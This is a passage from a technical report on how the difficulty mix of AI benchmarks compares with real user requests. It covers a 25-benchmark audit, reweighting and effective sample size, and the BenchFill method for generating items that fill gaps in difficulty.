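The result also doesn't measure difficulty. "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" and "Prove that there are infinitely many twin primes" have nearly the same words and topic, but the first is a textbook exercise and the second is far harder. A request for a birthday poem and a question about a bus timetable have little in common, yet both may be easy. Matching a benchmark's topics to a log can correct an imbalance such as ArenaHard's excess of coding, but the difficulty within each topic could still differ from that of the logged requests.

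### Estimating the difficulty mix of unlabelled requests

An evaluator with access to a log could estimate its difficulty mix in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of requests before filtering for quality, length or variety.
2. Predict each request's difficulty on a scale that already includes benchmark items.
3. Have people check a random subsample.
4. Use the checked requests to correct the predictions for the whole sample.

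One way to carry out the second step is to compare requests in pairs. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge which of two finance questions would take an analyst more effort. From about 77,000 judgements on some 4,000 questions, they estimated each question's difficulty with a *Bradley–Terry model*. Its basic formula is the one-parameter formula from item response theory, with a second question in place of the AI model.

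The team added questions from other benchmarks by having the judges compare them with anchor questions already on the scale. If the judges considered a new question harder than an anchor of difficulty 2 about half the time, the new question's difficulty would be about 2. The same method would work for logged requests, since the judges don't need an answer key.

The scale agreed fairly well with human effort. For 27 questions with recorded expert times, the rank correlation was 0.67, and the median time rose from 20 minutes in the easiest quarter to 60 in the hardest. The correlation with the scores of the team's own AI system was weaker, at −0.47 (negative because harder questions get lower scores), so judged effort only partly predicts which requests a system will fail.

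Finance experts wrote the *FrontierFinance* questions, so the benchmark doesn't show the difficulty mix of analysts' actual requests. Its "hard" level is the hardest third of its 220 public questions. Zhang and colleagues report that at most 2% of the questions in two other finance benchmarks are hard, but this only compares benchmarks with one another.

### Why predictions need correcting

As the MMLU text encoder showed, predicted difficulties bunch around the average. In a least-squares regression, true difficulty is the prediction plus an error that is uncorrelated with it, so the variances add up:

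variance of true difficulty = variance of predictions + variance of errors

The encoder explained about 13% of the variance in difficulty, so the standard deviation of its predictions is √0.13, or about 36%, of that of the true difficulties. The table shows the effect of this narrower spread, assuming that predicted and true difficulties both follow a bell curve with the same average. Items count as "easy" or "hard" if they are more than one true standard deviation from that average.

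| Level | True share | Share according to the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 68% | 99.4% |
| Hard | 16% | 0.3% |

Widening the spread of predicted difficulties to match the true spread would work only if the predictor were as accurate on real requests as on the benchmark. Even then, many individual requests would be assigned the wrong difficulty level.

Human checks avoid that assumption. Suppose that a predictor marks 5% of a very large sample as hard, and people check 600 requests at random. Of the 30 that the predictor had marked as hard, 18 (60%) really are. Of the other 570, 86 (15%) are also hard. The corrected share of hard requests is

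0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 15% ≈ 17%

This is more than three times the predictor's figure, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way.

The predictor adds little in this example. Of the 600 checked requests, 104 are hard, which is also 17%. When estimating average difficulty, a predictor that explains a share R² of the variance makes n checks about as precise as n/(1 − R²) checks without it. If R² is 13%, 600 checks are about as precise as 690 without a predictor, and if it is 50%, they are as precise as 1,200. A weak predictor can still help find rare hard requests if the evaluator checks more of the requests marked as hard and gives each of them less weight.

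The checks must measure difficulty rather than collect more opinions about it. Evaluators can time an expert doing the task. Alternatively, the expert can establish a correct answer, and evaluators can then run AI models of known ability on the request to place it on the existing scale. These measurements have errors too, and random errors make the spread of difficulty across requests look wider than it is, whereas predictions make it look narrower.

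For images, an evaluator could run the viewing-time experiment of Mayo and colleagues on a random sample of pictures from phones or cameras in use. The sample would need to come from the kind of device the system will use, because a household robot records whatever is in front of it, while people choose what to photograph with a phone and may delete blurred pictures.

### Tasks that never reach the log

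Even a perfect analysis of a log covers only the tasks people chose to bring. METR gives every model a fixed set of tasks, but users can avoid tasks they expect an AI to fail. Anthropic warns that this would make success rates in its data higher than the rates across all the tasks people could have brought.

Usage records can also hide progress. Suppose an office has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. The staff bring an older model all the easy tasks but only 10 of the hard ones. When a better model arrives, they bring it all 100 tasks.

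| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 40% | 60% |
| Hard tasks as a share of the log | 14% | 40% |
| Success rate in the log | 83% | 81% |
| Success rate if staff brought all 100 tasks | 70% | 81% |

The better model succeeds more often on both kinds of task, but the overall success rate in the log falls because people give it a larger share of hard tasks. A benchmark with the same mix of tasks as the older model's log would have too few hard ones to represent how people use the better model.

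The mix also depends on who uses a system and which model they choose. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users brought more tasks that require higher education and fewer personal ones. Paying users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, more often for coding and less often for tutoring. Logs from a company's strongest and cheapest models could therefore have different difficulty mixes, and neither would represent all of its users.

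People also bring harder work to AI. Anthropic estimates that the work tasks in Claude conversations require an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for tasks across the US economy. Some simple tasks may be missing because they are physical or quicker to do than to describe to a chatbot.

A company that wants to predict how well a model will serve its current users can ignore tasks missing from these records, because nobody is sending them. A company considering handing a whole job to AI needs to account for those tasks too. It could ask a group of workers to record everything they do for a few weeks, with or without AI, and draw its test items from that record.

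## Mathematical analysis and an audit of 25 benchmarks

After choosing a target mix, from usage records or otherwise, an evaluator still has to work out how far a benchmark departs from it and whether the difference matters. Sun and colleagues analyze both questions mathematically and then audit 25 benchmarks.

### The distance between two mixes

Sun and colleagues put every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. They compare a benchmark's mix of difficulties with a target mix using the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average shift in difficulty that would turn one mix into the other.

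Suppose a benchmark has items with difficulties 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the target difficulties are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Matching them in order, from easiest to hardest, gives the smallest average shift. The shifts are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the distance is their average, 0.3. Moving the item at 0.1 to 0.8 and the one at 0.3 to 0.2 would also produce the target, but the average shift would be 0.37.

The distance doesn't show whether a benchmark is too easy or too hard. A benchmark with items at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would be just as far from a target of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but it would be too hard instead of too easy. Evaluators have to look at the item difficulties to tell which it is.

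### How much the wrong mix can distort a comparison

The distance limits how misleading a comparison of two models can be. Sun and colleagues prove that

|lead on the benchmark − lead under the target mix| ≤ L × distance

Here L is the maximum rate at which one model's lead over the other changes along the difficulty scale. Moving an item along the scale changes the lead on that item by at most L times the distance moved, and averaging over all items gives the formula.

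In the earlier example, model A led by 5 points on easy items and trailed by 15 on hard ones. If its lead falls steadily from one end of the scale to the other, L is 20 points. With a distance of 0.3, the benchmark's result can be wrong by at most 6 points. The three-item example reaches this limit because the benchmark's items have an average difficulty of 0.2, where A leads by 1 point, and the target's average is 0.5, where B leads by 5.

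If a model's lead under the target mix is larger than L × distance, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly. B's lead of 5 points is smaller than the limit of 6, so the theorem allows a reversal, and one occurs here.

The audit does not measure L, which differs for every pair of models. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, is 0.164 from an even spread. If L is 20 points, the mix can shift a comparison by about 3 points, which hardly matters unless the models' scores are close. If L is 100 points, the shift can reach 16 points. A large distance is therefore a reason to check a ranking, but it is not evidence that the ranking is wrong.

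When the number of attempts is limited, chance adds to the possible error. A version of the theorem that accounts for this has an extra term of about 9 points, at 95% confidence, for 30 items with 32 attempts each. This is a conservative bound and the typical error is smaller, but on a small benchmark chance can matter as much as the mix.

### Why an even spread is the cautious choice

Sun and colleagues also ask which target to use when nobody knows where on the scale two models differ. Suppose one model leads by 10 points on average over the whole scale, and an evaluator gives 80% of the weight to the easier half and 20% to the harder half. In the worst case, the model is 100 points ahead on the harder half and 80 points behind on the easier half. Its average lead is still 10 points, but the weighted comparison puts it 44 points behind (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 80).

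With equal weights, the measured lead is 10 points wherever it occurs. By the theorem, every other target has a worse worst case, so only an even spread always preserves the average lead.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends largely on its starting point. An average "over the whole scale" already gives every stretch of difficulty equal weight. If the evaluator started from a model's average lead over real requests, the same reasoning would favour the mix of real requests. The theorem shows how to protect an evenly weighted average but doesn't establish whether evaluators should want one.

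Evaluators also usually know more than the argument for strict evenness assumes. A model that is 100 points ahead on half of the difficulty scale and 80 points behind on the other half would be very strange, and ruling out such cases weakens the argument.

### Improvements that fall into a gap

Benchmarks are also used to check whether training is working, and for this purpose gaps in coverage matter more than the overall mix of difficulties. Suppose a benchmark has items at difficulties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, and training raises a model's success rate by 20 points, but only on problems of difficulty 0.4 to 0.6. The benchmark has no items in that range, so the model's expected score stays the same, and repeating the benchmark won't reveal the improvement.

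The theorem applies to any statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the range of improvement is no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, then in the worst case the test detects the improvement only 5% of the time, however often the evaluator repeats the benchmark. If the range is wider, at least one item must lie inside it, and enough repeats will reveal the change.

For a 20-point improvement and 30 items, the test in the proof needs more than 320 attempts at each item, both before and after training. A sharper test might need fewer.

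The worst case also requires a gain that stops abruptly at the edge of the gap, whereas real gains probably fade gradually. The largest gap in AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics exam, is 0.179 wide. If a gain changes no faster than 100 points over the full scale, a 20-point gain in the middle of that gap would still be at least 11 points at the problems on either side.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea on the AIME problems from 2024, 2025 and 2026. For each year, they lightly trained one model to improve around a gap in difficulty. Its scores on the original 30 problems rose by only 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. They then added one problem at the gap's difficulty, written with their tool BenchFill. The measured gains were then 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all statistically significant. Adding a problem from a cruder rewriting method did not reveal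 the gains.

These figures imply that success on the added problem rose by about 72, 84 and 100 percentage points, while average success on the other 30 hardly changed. The experiment shows that one well-chosen problem can reveal a gain that the other problems do not reveal. It is weaker evidence that the problem's difficulty, rather than its content, made the difference, because training on similar problems could also produce such a large jump.

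### How the audit worked

The 25 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction following and computer tasks for AI agents. For 21 of them, Sun and colleagues ran 12 open models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. To choose these models, they divided a public leaderboard into ten bands, picked one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. Each model attempted each item between 4 and 32 times. For the four agent benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used existing results from 15 to 66 mostly stronger, proprietary models.

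The audit fitted the one-parameter formula from item response theory, adding a guessing value for multiple-choice questions. It then rescaled the item difficulties in each benchmark to run from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and measured how far they were from an even spread.

Leaving out one model at a time and refitting the difficulties never brought the correlation with the original values below 0.91, so no single model determines the results. This check can't rule out that a different dozen models would give different results, because any two of the refits share at least ten models.

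### What the audit found

A distance of 0 means a perfectly even spread, and a benchmark with every item at one end of the scale has a distance of 0.5. Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of 0.10 or more, and eight had a gap of 0.10 or more. The table shows seven of them. Its last column gives the average result for the same number of items placed at random between the easiest and the hardest.

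| Benchmark | Items | Distance from even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps, total | Five largest gaps, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 | 0.01 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 | 0.06 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 | 0.13 |
| AMC23 (mathematics exam) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 | 0.38 |
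| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 | 0.46 |
| AIME25 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 | 0.46 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 | 0.35 |

HumanEval is the only one of the 25 benchmarks that reaches 0.10 on both measures. The other uneven benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of items and don't have very large gaps, while most benchmarks with large gaps have few items.

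In AIME24 and AIME25, the five largest gaps take up about half of the difficulty range, mostly because each exam has only 30 problems. Thirty items scattered at random would leave 46% of the range in their five largest gaps, and evenly spaced items would leave 17%. Sun and colleagues reply that a gap in a small benchmark can hide an improvement whatever its cause. That is true, but the remedy is then to add more items, and nothing suggests that the exam's writers neglected particular difficulty levels.

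HumanEval's gaps are much larger than its number of items can explain, but coarse measurement may account for some of them. Each item had 48 attempts (4 by each of 12 models), and the one-parameter formula gives the same difficulty to all items with the same number of successes. The 164 items can therefore take at most 49 different difficulty values, so more attempts might fill some gaps without adding new items.

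The largest gaps are also uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.017 to 0.041. For example, CORE-Bench Hard's gap of 0.113 could easily be below the 0.10 threshold. The distances are less uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.020.

### A scale that each benchmark sets for itself

The audit sets each benchmark's easiest item to 0 and its hardest to 1. It therefore measures how difficulty is spread within that range, and can show that items bunch together but not that the benchmark is too easy overall. Items with fitted difficulties of −3, −2 and −1 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do items with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. A test for children and a test for experts could therefore get the same distance.

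One extreme item can also change the result. Four items with fitted difficulties of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a distance of 0.08 and a largest gap of 0.33. Adding an item of difficulty 9 squeezes the first four into the bottom third of the scale, which raises the distance to 0.21 and the largest gap to 0.67. Faulty items often look extremely hard, so one wrong answer key could make a well-spread benchmark look lopsided, with a large gap.

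### Even on one scale, uneven on another

Philosophers of probability know a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we know nothing else, it seems natural to spread our expectations evenly over side length, so we would expect half of the cubes to have sides under six inches. But it seems just as natural to spread our expectations evenly over face area, which gives a quarter, or over volume, which gives an eighth.

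A benchmark's distance from an even spread also depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. If difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, squaring them keeps the items in the same order but puts half of them in the lowest quarter of the scale. The distance rises from 0 to 0.17, and of the 25 benchmarks, only ScienceQA has a larger one.

The models' answers cannot show which scale is right. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, explains that analysts can stretch an IRT scale in some places and squeeze it in others, and the IRT model will fit just as well if they adjust its curves to match. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, transformed the scale in this way for six sets of real test results. Harder items had tended to have higher discriminations, and the transformation removed this pattern. According to Ballou, Lord later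 saw no firm reason to prefer the original scale to the transformed one.

The choice of scale has large practical effects. If an evaluator wants tasks that take people between 1 and 1,000 minutes, spreading them evenly on a logarithmic scale puts a third of them above 100 minutes, while spreading them evenly in minutes puts 90% above 100 minutes.

Sun and colleagues' scale is a reasonable convention, since steps of equal size within a benchmark multiply the odds of success by the same factor. But this doesn't explain why a benchmark should have the same number of items in each step.

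### When difficulty is not the whole story

The theorems assume that a model's success rate depends only on difficulty. If a benchmark's hard items are all about programming and a user's hard questions are all about law, the distance between their difficulty mixes could be zero, and the model that is worse for that user could still score higher on the benchmark.

An item's difficulty can change with its language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares fitted difficulties in English with those in other languages on two benchmarks, MMLU and MGSM, the latter a set of school mathematics problems. On average, 48% of MGSM items and 32% of MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty between English and the other language. Across both benchmarks, the average shift was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

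The audit's response tables also suggest that difficulty alone does not determine success. If success depended only on one ability per model and one difficulty per item, a stronger model would be at least as likely as a weaker one to solve any item. The weaker model did better in 4% of comparisons on AIME24 and 26% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Chance explains some of these cases, because each model attempted each MedQA question only four times. Sun and colleagues also tried formulas with two or three abilities per model, but most of those fits failed to converge, so the data neither support nor rule out several kinds of ability.

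If the one-parameter formula held exactly, it would also rule out the reversals described in the distortion theorem. But Sun and colleagues need the formula only to place items on the scale, and their theorems allow any pattern of success. Comparing the 12 models' success rates at each difficulty would show whether any pair swaps ranks as difficulty changes. It would also give a value for L, which would turn the distances into limits on the error in each comparison.

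### Choosing the target

The audit measures how far each benchmark is from an even spread of difficulty, not from real inputs, so a benchmark that matched its users' requests perfectly could still be far from even. The result that 10 of the 25 benchmarks are uneven matters only to someone who has a reason to want an even spread.

For anyone deciding whether to deploy a system, real use is the natural thing for a benchmark to represent. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, argues for this approach to evaluating search systems. It treats a benchmark as a sample of possible user requests and warns that the average score will be biased if the sample doesn't match what users ask.

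Even if evaluators can estimate the mix of real requests, a single average can hide poor results on the rare ones. Scale Labs recommends grouping requests by meaning and reporting the average for each group, so that the most common kind of request doesn't dominate the results. Evaluators could also report an average for each level of difficulty.

An even spread of difficulty makes more sense for tracking progress over several years, because a benchmark whose items are all equally hard measures precisely for a while and then becomes useless. The blog post *a benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that is sensitive only within a certain range. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, varying the difficulty widely extends this range but makes the readings noisier than if all the questions were about equally hard.

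The one-parameter formula shows how large this trade-off is. The table gives the typical error in a model's estimated ability for two 100-item tests.

| Model's ability | All items at difficulty 0 | Items spread evenly from −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The even test is somewhat less precise for a model of middling ability, but far more precise for a model that finds most of the items too easy. It also requires no information about users. This is a better argument for an even spread than the theorem about worst cases, because it rests on a purpose many evaluators share. It requires only enough items at every level that models will pass through, not exact evenness on any particular scale.

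Lord (1951), in *Considerations Regarding an Experimental Study of Peaked and Unpeaked Tests*, treats it as settled that a test used for a single pass-or-fail decision works best when all its items have about the same difficulty. Lord (1953), in *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty*, adds that a test-taker exactly on the borderline should have a 50% chance on each item, ignoring guessing. Lord warns that people often misread this as meaning that a test to select the top 10% of applicants needs items that 10% of applicants pass. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model has crossed a fixed capability threshold would likewise choose items near that threshold, regardless of what users ask.

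The case for favouring hard items is similar. Esposito and Zhang argue that an item distinguishes best between leading models when its difficulty is close to their ability. As models improve, easy items stop distinguishing between them, and most of the remaining information comes from hard items.

This argument supports choosing items near the ability of the models under test, not the hardest items available. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an item that every system fails is as uninformative as one that every system passes. Choosing only hard items can also change the mix of subjects. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* reports that in the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, the median difficulty is 1.65 for engineering questions and about 0.10 for computer science and for the humanities and social sciences. A set of the hardest questions would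 probably contain a much larger share of engineering questions than the original.

A stronger reason to depart from ordinary use is that some failures do much more harm than others. Suppose one request in 100 is critical, and failing it does 200 times as much harm as failing a routine one. The table shows the results for two models that each handle 10,000 requests.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
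| Failures on 9,900 routine requests | 198 (2%) | 396 (4%) |
| Failures on 100 critical requests | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
| All failures | 248 | 416 |
| Harm, counting a routine failure as 1 | 10,198 | 4,396 |

Model C fails less often, but model D does less than half as much harm. An evaluator who cares about harm should therefore weight each kind of request by its frequency multiplied by the harm a failure causes.

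Those weights favour cases where mistakes do more harm, which are not always hard cases. Reading the dose on a prescription is easy, for example, but a mistake can kill. A benchmark that only added more difficult medical questions could miss such errors, while a record of real use would at least include the prescriptions. No measure of difficulty includes the harm a mistake does, so people who know the consequences of each kind of failure have to judge it.

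## Building and reweighting evaluation sets by difficulty

Once evaluators have chosen a target mix, they can reweight a benchmark's existing items or change which items it contains. Reweighting takes less work because it requires only the item-level results that evaluators already have.

### Giving each item a weight

In *reweighting*, each item's weight depends on its level of difficulty:

weight = target share of that level / benchmark's share of that level

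The benchmark has 80 easy and 20 hard items, but the target is half easy and half hard. Each easy item therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard item a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Model A's 76 correct easy answers count as 47.5 and its 8 correct hard answers as 20, so it scores 67.5 out of 100. Model B scores 45 + 27.5 = 72.5 and moves ahead of Model A.

Survey researchers use the same weights when a sample contains too few people of some kind. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), a paper on survey samples, stresses that this correction has a price in precision. The usual measure of that price comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, and *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) gives the formula:

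effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 100 items this is 100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 / 156.25 = 64. The weighted score is about as precise as a plain average over 64 items that already had the target mix.

The price rises quickly as hard items become scarcer. The table keeps the half-and-half target and 100 items in total.

| Hard items in the benchmark | Weight of each hard item | Effective sample size |
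|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 64 |
| 10 | 5 | 36 |
| 5 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 | 50 | 4 |
| 0 | none possible | none |

Kish's formula assumes that results vary equally at every difficulty level. Model A almost always passes easy items but passes only 40% of hard ones, so its results vary much more on hard items, and the few hard items account for most of the uncertainty in its score. Allowing for this, the weighted set is about as precise as a balanced set of 46 items for A and 50 for B. Reweighting corrects the mix of items but adds no evidence about the hard ones, so each weighted score still has a typical error of nearly 6 points, and B's five-point lead could easily be luck.

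*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark prompts in different people's writing styles. Some prompts produced no acceptable rewrite, and the success rate varied with difficulty, so the rewritten set could contain too many easy questions. To correct for this, the researchers sorted the original prompts into ten difficulty levels by the models' average performance, then weighted each level by its share of the original benchmark. This keeps a change in difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of writing style. Because the weights reproduce the original benchmark's mix of difficulty, they don't make the score more representative of real use.

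### Empty levels and mismatched topics

If one request in ten is very hard and the benchmark has no very hard items, the formula for the weight divides by zero. An evaluator can merge "very hard" with "hard", but this assumes models do equally well on both. A model that solves 40% of hard requests and 10% of very hard ones would be scored as if it solved 40% of both. Extending a fitted curve into the empty range avoids merging, but the result is a prediction about items no model has attempted.

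Weighting by difficulty level also doesn't correct for differences within a level. A benchmark's hard items may all be only slightly harder than medium, while users' hard requests are much harder. Narrower levels reduce this problem, but each level then has fewer items, so the weights are larger and more levels are empty.

Weighting also helps only as far as the weighting variable predicts the result. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* describes Jang and colleagues' simulation of Korean election polls, in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error. Weighting questions by school grade would probably help as little.

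Even a good measure of difficulty does not capture what an item is about. *REAP* (2026), a method for building coding benchmarks from a company's own usage, lists several ways public benchmarks differ from that usage. Public benchmarks consist mainly of Python, while the company's programmers also work in Hack, C++ and Kotlin. Benchmark tasks tend to be bug fixes with a structured description, whereas real requests are informal, often incomplete, and involve reorganising old code and adding features about as often as fixing bugs.

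Suppose a model solves 60% of hard Python tasks and 20% of hard Kotlin tasks. A benchmark has 18 hard Python tasks and two hard Kotlin ones, while users' hard requests are half Python and half Kotlin. The model would solve 56% of the benchmark's hard tasks but only 40% of users' hard requests. Weighting by difficulty alone wouldn't correct this, because all 20 hard tasks would get the same weight. Weighting by difficulty and language together would, but if half of all requests are hard and the benchmark has 100 tasks, each hard Kotlin task would get a weight of 12.5, and the two together would determine a quarter of the score.

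*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) estimates deployment-weighted scores under two assumptions. The benchmark must include every kind of input that occurs in use, and a model must do as well on each kind in the benchmark as it does in use. Evaluators can check the first assumption by looking for levels with no benchmark items. The second is harder to check because the differences that matter may not have been recorded. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the error that such unrecorded differences can cause, but notes that estimating their effect directly would require knowing what they are.

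### Removing items instead of weighting them

Sun and colleagues correct the mix by discarding items from overfull parts of the difficulty scale. Their algorithm divides the target distribution into as many equal portions as there are items to keep, and takes the middle of each portion as a target difficulty. It then goes through these difficulties in order and picks the closest unused item for each.

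To select four items spread evenly across difficulty, the target difficulties are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the benchmark has items at 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95, the algorithm keeps those at 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95. The three it drops all come from the easy end, where most of the items are. The same steps work for any target, including an estimated mix of real requests.

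In the 80/20 example, an even split would keep all 20 hard items and 20 of the easy ones. The typical error in model A's score would be 6.0 points, compared with 5.6 if the evaluator kept all 100 items and weighted them. The increase is small because the hard items cause most of the error in both cases. Dropping 60 easy items also reduces the work in every later run.

Sun and colleagues tried the algorithm on eight mathematics benchmarks with an even target. They compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking by average score on the other seven. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Randomly chosen subsets of the same size reached only 0.895, so the gain did not come from the smaller size.

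However, about 60% of the total improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79. The correlations for three of the eight benchmarks did not change. The other seven benchmarks are also a weak standard of comparison, because they are all mathematics tests and several are unevenly spread in difficulty too. Closer agreement among them does not show that the scores better match what users experience.

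### Do reweighted benchmarks predict performance in use?

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark builders publish a deployment-weighted score for a few typical settings alongside the usual average. The weighted score is more trustworthy only if it predicts success in those settings better than the average does. Several studies come close to testing this, but they weight or choose items by something other than difficulty.

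*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. They used the answers of 4,364 language models to 21,065 questions from five benchmarks to learn a weight for each question. The training data consists of pairs of models, each labeled with the model a judge prefers. Training adjusts the weights until the preferred model tends to get the higher weighted score. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with more than 70 billion parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between the benchmark and each judge's preferences.

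| Judge and quality judged | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, helpfulness | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| GPT2, helpfulness | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| ArmoRM, honesty | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| DPA, honesty | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The improvement is large and carries over to models not used in the training. But the ratings came from *reward models*, programs trained to imitate people's or GPT-4's ratings, which scored answers to prompts from another benchmark, IFEval. The experiment involved no users, so it shows only that weighting one set of questions can make it predict ratings on another.

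The method also needs a lot of data, about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. The right twenty models can be enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues identified good groups only by trying many and could not find a way to pick them in advance. They also acknowledge that an evaluator who already has reliable preferences for so many models may not need the benchmark.

*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) fits weights to benchmark items so that the weighted total predicts people's overall satisfaction with each model, rated on a six-point scale. These ratings are closer to real use than a reward model's score. As in the previous study, an item can gain weight for any reason that makes it predictive, so a successful prediction would not show that the benchmark's difficulty mix was the problem.

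Two older projects chose existing benchmark questions to resemble what people ask. *MixEval* (2024) matched questions to real web queries and compared the resulting scores with votes on Chatbot Arena. Choosing individual questions this way improved the agreement, whereas mixing whole benchmarks in matching proportions made a negligible difference. *MixEval-X* (2024) extended the approach to other kinds of input and output. On questions about images, its ranking of models correlated at 0.98 and 0.96 with two leaderboards based on users' votes. These correlations don't isolate the effect of difficulty, because matching by content also changes topic and style. The harder version of the same image test correlated at about 0.95 with both leaderboards, so a considerable change in difficulty hardly affected the ranking.

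How well a test agrees with real-world use can also depend on which score is compared. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) evaluates tools that comment on proposed changes to software. Its offline part has 50 changes, each with an expert list of faults. Its online part records whether developers acted on the tools' comments in more than 500,000 changes. The two parts' rankings of the tools had a correlation of 0.69 when based on precision, the share of comments that were worthwhile, but −0.05 when based on F1, which also counts how many of the faults a tool found. The study did not reweight the test, but it shows that a fixed test can predict one aspect of use but not another.

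A direct test of difficulty weights would be fairly simple. An evaluator could estimate the difficulty mix of one sample of logged requests, weight a benchmark's items to match it, and then measure several models' success rates on a second sample. If the weighted scores came closer to those rates than the unweighted averages did, the improvement would justify the precision lost by weighting.

### Rewriting items to fill a gap

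When a level has no items, someone has to make some. Sun and colleagues' tool BenchFill does this by rewriting existing items until one lands where the benchmark needs it:

1. Find the widest gap between neighbouring items on the difficulty scale and aim for its midpoint.
2. Take the four items whose difficulties are closest to that midpoint.
3. Ask a language model to rewrite each of them into four new versions. The prompt states the target difficulty and shows up to 16 nearby items with their difficulties as a guide.
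4. Have a second language model check the answer to each new version, and discard those with wrong answers.
5. Run models of known ability on the remaining versions, and use their results to place each version on the benchmark's existing scale.
6. Add these versions to the pool and repeat from step 2, for up to eight rounds or until one is within 0.01 of the target.
7. Give the closest version to at least three human experts, who check it before it enters the benchmark.

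Repeated rewriting matters because language models cannot reliably write a problem of a requested difficulty on the first attempt. After each round, the rewriting model works from examples closer to the target difficulty. Sun and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one that makes the same number of rewrites from randomly chosen items, without feedback.

Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, with reductions ranging from 21% (IFEval) to 39% (Gaokao2023en). The simpler method reduced it by 18% on average.

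A reduction of a third is close to the 35% that perfect placement would have achieved. The possible reduction is limited because a new item splits a gap without removing it. Suppose a benchmark's four largest gaps are 0.18, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, so the top three add up to 0.40. New items at the midpoints of the top three split them into pairs of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05. The three largest gaps are now 0.09, 0.09 and 0.08, which add up to 0.26, a reduction of 35%.

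On average, the chosen items' fitted difficulty was 0.005 from the target. The true distance is probably larger, because BenchFill picks the version whose measured difficulty is closest to the target, and some versions will be close partly by chance. This concern is greatest for benchmarks such as IFEval, where each of the 12 models attempted each item only four times. Retesting the chosen items with fresh attempts would give an unbiased figure.

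This testing takes a lot of computation. Eight rounds can produce 128 versions for a single gap. On the AIME mathematics exams, 12 models each attempt every version 32 times, so one new problem could take up to about 49,000 answers.

Experts still need to check the items, because a search for very hard ones tends to favour faulty items that the automatic check missed. Sun and colleagues also released enlarged versions of four mathematics exams, after people reviewed every generated problem and removed the poor ones. AMC23 grew from 40 problems to 80, and the three AIME exams grew from 30 each to between 50 and 53, so at least two-fifths of the problems in each enlarged exam are rewrites. The rewrites fill gaps in difficulty, but they add less variety of subject than the same number of independent problems would, because they are based on the same few originals.

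Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) argue in *SSP-Bench* that when a test set is generated, no selection method can make up for difficulty levels or topics missing from the pool of candidates. Their system writes new questions about safety, security and privacy and takes the correct answers from outside sources, such as Wikipedia for factual questions. During writing, a group of small models attempts the questions, and their results show where the pool has too few. The system then uses other models' results to choose the final items. The models in the final ranking take part in neither stage, so their own lucky or unlucky answers don't influence which items they face.

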